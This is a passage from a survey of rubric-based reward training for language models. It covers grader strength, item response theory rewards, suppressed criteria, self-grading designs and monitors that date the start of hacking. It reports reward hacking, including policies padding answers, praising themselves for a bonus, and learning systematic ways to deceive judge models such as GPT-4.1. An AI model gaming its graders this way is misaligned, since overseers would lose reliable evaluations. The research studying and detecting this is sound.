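Most of the remaining shortfall seems to come from the checklists. After 200 steps with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy scored 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 86.6% with the true requirements as the checklist, compared with 87.2% for the rule-based program.

The checklist helped the weaker grader more, as the analysis predicts for noisy verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B, it beat the single verdict by 3.4 points on IFEval. With GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% to 85.0%. But some of what looks like noise in whole-answer verdicts may be legitimate judgment. If a prompt asks for two science fiction books, a grader might reject an answer that lists *1984* because it considers the book political fiction, while the program only checks that the list has two entries.

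### Using the pattern of verdicts

The landlord emails A and B tied because a sum keeps only the total. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use the whole pattern of verdicts instead. Item response theory comes from exam design, where it estimates a student's ability from which questions they answered correctly. Yazdani and colleagues treat an answer as the student and its criteria as the questions. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

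$$P_j(z)=\Phi\bigl(a_j(z-b_j)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts both from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the researchers update it during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts together, given a prior that favours average quality. If two criteria separate answers equally sharply, failing the easier one is stronger evidence of a poor answer, because even good answers often fail the harder one.

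With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this reward beat ordinary points by an average of 1.7 percentage points across four datasets. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1, and each condition had only one training run, so the improvement may not be general. Grading fewer criteria looks more useful. Between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, which suggests that many verdicts add little. Judging only the most informative half of the criteria gave results within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading.

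The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That is doubtful for the landlord email, where a firmer request may be less polite. When it calculates the reward, the method also ignores the developer's weights and instead weights each criterion by how much it reveals about quality.

Training can discourage a good feature even when the reward for each answer is sensible. In the landlord example, the polite emails, B and D, have advantages of +0.94 and −1.41, which add up to −0.47. GRPO applies an email's advantage to all its tokens, including the polite ones, so on balance this group discourages politeness, although the rubric rewards it.

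Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, call such criteria suppressed. When they trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, more than 25% of the samples had at least one suppressed criterion. They also identify unexplored criteria, which no answer in the group meets. GRPO can't teach these because every answer loses the same points.

For a suppressed criterion, CriPO prompts the policy to rewrite the low-scoring answer without the good feature. Words from the original that become very improbable in the rewrite probably expressed that feature. CriPO removes the penalty from those words, or gives them a small positive advantage if no high-scoring answer has the feature. In the example, it would stop penalising D's polite phrases but not the rest of the email. For unexplored criteria, the policy is given its best answer and the criteria that answer missed, and CriPO then trains it to predict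 words as it would after seeing both.

CriPO scored 3.3 points higher than GRPO on average over five medical and scientific benchmarks, and 1.2 points higher than the best competing method. Training took about 7% longer. The correction for suppressed criteria modestly reduced the share of medical test prompts with such criteria, from 25.1% to 22.7%. It also locates the relevant words only roughly, since 44.3% of the tokens it selected were punctuation or formatting.

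A simpler approach is to introduce the criteria gradually. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight so that the older ones don't outweigh it. In a creative writing test, people preferred the trained model's work over the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also replaces scores with pairwise comparisons, so this result can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

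## Does a stronger grader prevent reward hacking?

GPT-4o-mini is cheap enough to grade every answer in a long training run, but Fan and Yoon found that it often gives credit for content that isn't there. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI found that using a stronger grader removes much of the reward hacking but not all of it. A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes in applying a rubric, but if the rubric omits something important, a policy can exploit the omission even when every verdict is correct.

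### The same rubrics under two graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones. They ran the training twice in each subject with identical settings, except that GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B the other. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which never supplied a reward, then scored the answers. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the grader, so any difference between their scores comes from their verdicts.

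Before training, the researchers compared several graders with the panel's majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it usually erred by being too generous. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly refused it in 4.4%. A newer model isn't necessarily a better grader. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical verdicts, because it gave undeserved credit in 37.1% of them.

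To measure hacking, the researchers looked at the policy's answers every 25 training steps and picked out the criteria that had newly earned credit from the grader since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

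Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion at check $t$ but didn't at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the landlord email newly earns 5 points for saying what is broken, 3 for setting a date and 2 for politeness. If the panel unanimously rejects only the date, the exploitation rate is 3/10.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

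These rates are much higher than the graders' ordinary error rates because they cover only criteria that newly earn credit, and most verdicts don't change between two checks. If 10 criteria out of 100 earn new credit and 2 of them don't deserve it, the exploitation rate is 20%, though the grader has made only two new mistakes in 100 verdicts. The rate can also rise when real improvements become rarer, because mistakes then make up a larger share of the new credit.

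Under the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the policy improved at first and then got slightly worse. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising almost to the end. The HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, and then fell to 27.7% at step 450. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

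A more capable policy didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The panel's verdicts can be wrong. On about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on a 100-point measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel members with 80.2, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the 15–21% under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be disagreement between equally good graders. But the rate excludes any undeserved credit that even one panel member accepts, so the paper treats it as a lower bound. Each condition had only one training run, but the difference between the two graders is too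 large for this to matter much.

### How graders give undeserved credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these into three kinds. The landlord email can illustrate each of them:

- The grader accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The criterion asks what is broken and since when, and the email says only that the heating is broken.
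- The grader treats something unstated as stated (34.6%). The email ends "I hope to hear from you soon", and the grader counts this as requesting a repair by a definite date.
- The grader matches the topic and not the specific claim (29.4%). The criterion asks for the fault in the heating, and the grader accepts a general complaint about a cold flat.

Clearer instructions probably wouldn't remove the first kind. The grading prompt already told the grader to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing, except for examples listed after words such as "including". Splitting compound criteria, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend, seems more promising.

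GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The paper concludes that the mistakes reflect general limits of checking answers against a rubric, rather than weaknesses specific to one model. Two graders from the same company are weak evidence for that conclusion, but the results do suggest that a developer who upgrades from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B should expect fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

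### Knowing when to stop

If a weak grader is useful for the first 200 steps, a developer could simply stop there. The difficulty is knowing when. The grader's own reward gives no warning, and a panel of three leading models is expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check:

1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
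2. They calculate how probable each answer is under the policy, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it.
3. They take the difference per token and average it over all the answers.

For one answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, to a question $x$ with rubric $C$, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}$$

The average is normally negative, because an answer written to fit a rubric is more probable when the policy can see the rubric. As the average approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

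Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when given the rubric, about twice the best score that training under GPT-4o-mini produced without it. The quality of these answers stayed about the same throughout training, so a shrinking gap means the answers written without the rubric were improving.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The practical benefit was modest. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where GPT-4o-mini's reward peaked.

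The gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. In the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, even though the answers had by then become worse in several ways.

### When every verdict is right and the answer is worse

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen2.5-7B with the policy at the end of that run. Given the rubrics, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original's answers on 78.4%. A weak grader can't explain this reversal, because the same models judged both times. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

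| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are the likely explanation. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric's author can list what a good answer contains but not every way an answer could be misleading or irrelevant. Gunjal and colleagues had similar trouble with their pitfall criteria, which made no difference to the trained policy's score.

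The policy learned to include what the rubrics rewarded. The weighted share of criteria it met for including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a stock sentence about seeing a doctor may be enough to meet. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

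Longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. When the policy met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, it also made more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). These are only correlations, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline.

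The 78.4% also depends on the wording of the judges' instructions, which told them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it directly penalises the kind of answer the policy had learned to write, and no physicians compared the answers. The preference for the original model was much weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the judges without a rubric favoured it in 407 of 718 clear-cut comparisons, or 57%. Still, the wording alone is unlikely to explain the decline, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found an even clearer one using criteria that physicians had written.

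The stronger grader reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Some of the harm that seems to come from a badly designed rubric therefore comes from bad grading. To remove the rest, a developer would have to change the rubric, for instance by adding penalties or revising it as new faults appear.

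### Which biases a policy finds first

Both of these problems are hard to study in ordinary training, because nobody knows in advance which biases a grader has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, the model Qwen3.5-27B first scores an answer against its rubric. A second judge, running on the same model, then adds a bonus if the answer has a chosen feature:

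$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The feature can be certain words, good wishes to the reader, praise of the answer itself or a particular layout. The researchers train the policy on the combined reward but can still see the clean score. They date the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature have both passed set thresholds.

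They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on medical prompts and on instruction-following prompts. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Good wishes | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | step 301 |
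| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, which means the odds of finding it were about half as high in good answers as in the others. Training on the clean score therefore discourages self-praise by making the answers that contain it less probable. Good wishes were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, so the clean score did not discourage them, and the policy started exploiting the bonus for good wishes almost 400 steps earlier than the bonus for self-praise.

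The pattern rests on only six runs and isn't perfect, since the run with the highest odds ratio was the third to start hacking. It did hold when the researchers varied the size of the bonus. The two runs without hacking suggest that the policy must also sometimes write the rewarded feature before it can learn to exploit it. In medicine, the policy exploited good wishes sooner than any other feature, but in instruction following it never exploited them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because good wishes are rare in instruction-following answers.

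After the policy finds a bias, the bias seems to spread faster if the feature is easier to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. Layout was the only feature that spread slowly.

Reward hacking that starts late can still do a lot of damage. Normal training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, the worst result of the medical runs. A 300-step trial of this grader would not have revealed the problem.

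The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in the training logs, without access to the clean score. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the start in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, which used the layout bonus. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with good wishes looks harmless, and a monitor can see the problem only by comparing early answers with late ones.

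CHERRL's policy exploited its grader even though the grader was far larger. But the bonus was artificial and large, so the experiment doesn't show how often a strong grader has such a bias naturally. It does show that a policy will probably first exploit the biases that are hardest to distinguish from quality.

### Graders that reason before they score

Another way to strengthen a grader is to let it reason at length before giving a score. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, compared this with scoring directly. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 graders to reproduce them. They then used these graders to train policies, which they evaluated with GPT-OSS-120B.

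After training, the direct graders and the reasoning graders agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well on finished answers. But policies trained with the direct graders learned to hack the reward, while those trained with the reasoning graders received very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. A reasoning grader with 4 billion parameters produced a policy that GPT-OSS-120B scored much higher than one trained with a 14-billion-parameter direct grader. Giving the direct graders rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't close the gap.

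When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success for reasoning graders, they found that the policies had learned a systematic way to deceive language-model judges. It worked on both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. One policy, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several leading models. This happened even though the researchers had seen manipulative answers in early experiments and added a rule against them to the grading prompt.

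One reason may be that the reasoning graders learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, which the researchers found essential to the graders' success. A policy that deceives such a grader has a good chance of deceiving its teacher too. But GPT-4.1 wasn't the teacher, so the weakness must extend beyond the graders and the model they learned from.

GPT-OSS-120B is also the strong grader in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where it was much harder to deceive. The same grader can evidently be fairly safe in one training setup and easy to deceive in another. Mahmoud and colleagues had it judge specific criteria, trained for fewer than 500 steps, and used a penalty to limit how far the policy could drift from its starting point. Liu and colleagues used a single overall score, trained for up to 1,200 steps, and applied no such penalty. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody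 has tested them separately.

### Can a very small grader do better?

One reported comparison seems to contradict all of this, but it may be based on an error. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* reports that training with a grader of only 0.6 billion parameters produced a policy that averaged 70.0 on twelve benchmarks. Stash's *Trend 2 — The bottleneck is the critic, not the generator*, a summary of workshop papers, adds that a grader with 14 billion parameters produced one that averaged only 66.7, which would mean that a weaker grader can be the better choice. But the paper's abstract also gives 66.7 as the average for a different comparison, with rubrics by GPT-4.1, so the summary may have mixed up two results.

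*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the full version of the work, has a more complete comparison. It trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write rubrics, switching between the two every 50 steps. A small model with fixed weights, normally Qwen3-1.7B, applies the rubrics. A rubric earns a reward if it leads this grader to score the policy's current answer above one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. This assumes that the policy has improved in the meantime.

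Training makes the rubrics easier to grade with. One question asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area", which the grader could check only by doing the maths. After training, it put 80% of the weight on a criterion that gives the correct area, 144, so the grader only had to look for that number. The model writing the rubric now does the maths, so its mistakes carry over into the grading.

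Li and colleagues repeated the training with graders of six sizes. They also measured how often each grader, using its trained rubrics, picked the best answer on a standard test, RewardBench 2:

| Grader's parameters | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1% | 67.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3 |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1 |
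| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0 |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 67.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter grader did better than the smallest one here, but there is no consistent trend with grader size. The paper suggests that larger graders tolerate vague criteria, which gives the rubric writer less reason to be precise. That would explain the drop from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, but not the recovery at 14 billion.

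Chance is a simpler explanation. Two short coding tests account for about 70% of the difference between the graders with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In another experiment in the paper, the policy averaged 69.5, slightly higher than any policy in the table, although only 23% of its rubrics were still in the required format by the end of training. If the average doesn't change when most rubrics are malformed, it is probably a poor measure of the grader's quality too.

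Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubrics the same and changed only the grader, and the stronger grader was clearly better. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the rubrics adapted to each grader, so a small grader got rubrics that suited it. Most of the twelve benchmarks have known answers or tests that a program can run, and they wouldn't detect the padding and extra false claims that appeared in the medical answers. So Li and colleagues' result suggests that a sufficiently explicit rubric reduces how much the grader needs to know, but it doesn't show that weak graders are safer.

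In the same paper, Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model, was right 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, far ahead of every grader in the table, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.7, the lowest in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues also found that graders with similar accuracy produced very different policies. A benchmark tests a grader on answers that other models wrote, whereas a policy in training keeps moving towards the answers that its grader overrates.

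## How does a model grade its own outputs during training?

In most of the experiments described so far, the grader and the policy were different models. In self-grading, one model does both jobs. It may miss its own mistakes, so developers give the grader information that the policy didn't produce.

Developers have brought outside information into the grading at different points. Researchers at Meta used human rankings to teach a model to grade before it began scoring its own answers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, kept correcting its grader throughout training with results from tasks that a program can check. A later team at Meta kept the grader fixed and gave it rubrics drawn from published research. The model being trained never saw those rubrics.

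### Training on self-assigned scores

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked the answers. The first set had 3,200 instructions, each with a top-ranked human answer. The second had 1,630 examples and taught the model to grade. The researchers made this second set by training a version of the model on the first set alone, having it evaluate several answers to the same prompt, and keeping the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

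The resulting model then went through two rounds of self-grading. Each round had five steps:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a finished Meta chatbot, invents new prompts, using a few existing ones as examples.
2. The model under training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, because the scores vary between attempts, and the researchers take the average.
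4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard them.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model both writes and grades in the next round.

If the four emails to the landlord have average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0, DPO uses only the first and the last, as a pair. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Training on the best answers alone didn't help, so training apparently needed the contrast with the bad ones.

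The grading prompt awards one point at a time. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for being useful. The fourth requires a well-organised answer that is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, so it partly rewards style. The fifth requires expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with one that described five levels of quality to choose from.

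### What two rounds of self-grading changed

To measure progress, Yuan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also tested how often the model's grades agreed with human rankings, and ran standard tests with known answers. They count the initial training on human data as the first of three iterations, so only the last two columns show the effect of self-grading.

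| Measure | After the human data | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the improvement. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the later models by growing margins over a model trained only on the 3,200 instructions. This makes it less likely that GPT-4's bias explains the whole improvement, although 50 prompts is a small sample and people can also favor longer answers.

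Training on 1,630 grading examples from people raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-grading added only 3 points, and part of that gain may be chance because the test set had just 541 examples. The researchers suggest that grading improved because it is a task with instructions, and the model was getting better at following instructions in general.

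The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval, and it got slightly worse on the two tests with known answers in the table. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant prompts, few of which involve reasoning, and conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. On MT-Bench, another test, GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, and the model's average mark for maths, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 over the same two rounds. The tasks are different, so the results don't strictly conflict, but GPT-4's marks alone would have given a more favourable picture than the tests with known answers.

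Another outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, took part in the training. Every 200 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the model and had Claude 2 compare that copy's answers to 253 prompts with the previous copy's. The policy supplied every reward, but the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop optimising for them. The experiment ran for only two rounds and had this safeguard, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a model went on grading itself indefinitely. The researchers expect the improvement to level off.

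### Judging the judgments

In this design, new training data improves the model's answers but never directly improves its grading. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses this by adding a third step. After writing and grading its answers, the model compares its own evaluations and picks the better ones. Preference training then makes evaluations like the chosen ones more probable. For the landlord email, the model might write one evaluation that only praises the tone and another that points out the missing date, and then choose the second.

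The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a length control because answers otherwise kept getting longer. Their model did better than one trained with ordinary self-rewarding, and its judgments agreed more closely with those of people and GPT-4. They used no additional human feedback, but Meta had already trained the starting model on a great deal of it.

Having the model judge its own evaluations can correct carelessness, such as an evaluation that ignores half of the question, but is much less likely to correct a false belief. If the model believes that the law requires repairs within fourteen days, it will probably prefer an evaluation that praises an email for citing that deadline.

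### Updating the critic with checkable tasks

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a trillion-parameter model, describes self-grading as one part of a much larger training programme. Maths, logic and coding tasks have verifiable rewards, but for creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own answers.

Moonshot first trains the model as a critic, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs. The report calls the two the "K2 actor" and "K2 critic" but doesn't specify whether they share the same weights at every step or how the ranking becomes a numerical reward.

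The critic compares the answers using a combination of rubrics:

- Core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from any answer. One asks for clarity and relevance, which includes giving a single, definite answer when the user wants a choice. Another asks for natural conversation, and the last for an objective tone without flattery or remarks about the question itself.
- Prescriptive rubrics forbid specific ways of gaming the reward. An answer must not open with a compliment such as "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is a good answer.
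- Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of instructions.

The rule against self-justification seems sensible, because the policy in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments learned to praise its own answers once praise earned a bonus. But K2, as the critic, may weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", according to the report, even though Moonshot can make some of them mandatory. Part of the grading standard therefore comes from the model and can change as the model changes.

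To keep the critic accurate, Moonshot also trains it on the policy's attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. For example, if a program shows that only one of two solutions to a maths problem is correct, the critic could learn to prefer that one. The attempts come from the current policy, so the critic trains on the kinds of mistakes the policy is making now. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues instead used human rankings that were all collected in advance and reflected other people's answers.

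Moonshot expects this training to carry over to tasks that no program can check. This is plausible when the critic judges an essay with a faulty argument, which may resemble a faulty proof. It is less plausible for the landlord email, because the critic can't learn from maths problems or unit tests how firm a tenant can be without being rude.

K2's training has other safeguards that don't depend on the critic's preferences. A separate check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and a judge is trained to find factual claims that the material provided doesn't support. Each type of task also has a token limit. The system cuts off and penalizes answers that exceed it, which limits the growth in length that Yuan and colleagues observed.

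### A preference for confident answers

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous, because the core rubrics reward decisive answers and the prescriptive ones penalise hedging such as "I might be wrong". Neither of the two prescriptive rules listed in the report mentions hedging, so the critic may be applying a broader rule than the published one.

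Suppose one email tells the landlord that the law requires repairs within fourteen days, and another says that this may be the law but the tenant is still checking. If the critic lacks knowledge of the law, the first email scores higher on these rubrics, although the second is more honest. The verifiable tasks probably wouldn't correct this, because a program that checks a maths answer marks only the result, not how confidently the policy states it.

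The report credits self-critique with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and other areas, but it doesn't compare K2 with a version trained without the method. K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard v2. This is weak evidence of quality, because the far smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained scored about as well there by deceiving the judge. K2 also ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes from real users. Those votes are better evidence that people liked the model, but they reflect everything that went into it, not only self-critique.

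*Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents Moonshot's "generative reward models" as a continuation of K2's self-critique. These are language models that assess answers against the company's values, and Moonshot now applies them to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or websites, as well as to chat. They supplement the verified rewards. For a website, a program might check that the code runs while the reward model judges how the page looks. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics for different tasks, so that the policy can't succeed by exploiting the flaws of just one.

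The description of these reward models doesn't specify whether the model in training does the grading itself. For one set of synthetic visual puzzles, the grader is an older model, Kimi K2.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and again reports reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and combined their abilities in a single model. The general teachers presumably still needed a grader for open-ended answers, but the article doesn't identify it.

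### Giving the grader a hidden rubric

Moonshot changes the critic during training to keep up with the policy. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did the opposite and kept the grader frozen. They wanted a model to write research plans, which are difficult to verify because carrying out a plan can take months. The plans that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote were graded by a copy of the same model from before training, in the following way:

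1. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reads a published paper and picks out up to three insights. For each, it writes a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference plan.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 narrows the criteria down to ten and chooses the best of the three sets.
3. The policy sees only the research goal and writes eight plans.
4. The frozen copy sees each plan together with the criteria, the reference plan and seven general guidelines, which include having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. It first lists the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each criterion, it names every guideline that the relevant part of the plan violates.
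5. A criterion counts as met only if the grader names no violations. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or not in the required format. GRPO then updates the policy.

One research goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them better. Five of its ten criteria are requirements already stated in the goal, such as working for a large number of tools. The other five come from the paper, for example that the method should explore many different ways to use a tool, and that it should detect when further revisions have stopped being useful. The policy has to come up with these ideas itself, while the grader only has to check whether a plan includes them, so the same model can be more useful as a grader than its own plans would suggest.

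The grader lists weaknesses first because the researchers found that models small enough for them to run graded too leniently without this step. Listing weaknesses first also brought the grader's scores closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4.

The paper describes its method as needing no external human supervision, which is true only of the training loop. The criteria for machine learning came from 6,872 papers that people had written and reviewed, and two other companies' or teams' models turned them into rubrics. The researchers measured how much this information helped by training a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, and having Claude Sonnet 4 grade its plans:

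| Training of the 4-billion-parameter policy | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Full method with a 30-billion-parameter grader | 29.7% |
| Without the criteria from the papers | 20.9% |
| Without the general guidelines | 19.8% |

The papers were far more useful as a source of criteria than as a source of plans to copy. The criteria from the papers and the general guidelines each contributed about 9 or 10 points. Imitating the reference plans made the policy much worse, because it copied their style but stopped following even explicit requirements in the research goal. The reference plans scored only 24.1%, because Llama 4 Maverick had left out many important details.

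### The experts' verdict

In the main test, which took 225 hours, 25 machine-learning experts compared the original model's plans with the trained model's plans for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice.

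| Question to the experts | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence from any of these designs that self-grading can produce a real improvement, since the experts gave their own opinions and had no part in the training. However, while the trained model's plans were more thorough, they had more unnecessary steps, and the experts usually found the original model's plans more feasible.

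### How long the self-grades stayed reliable

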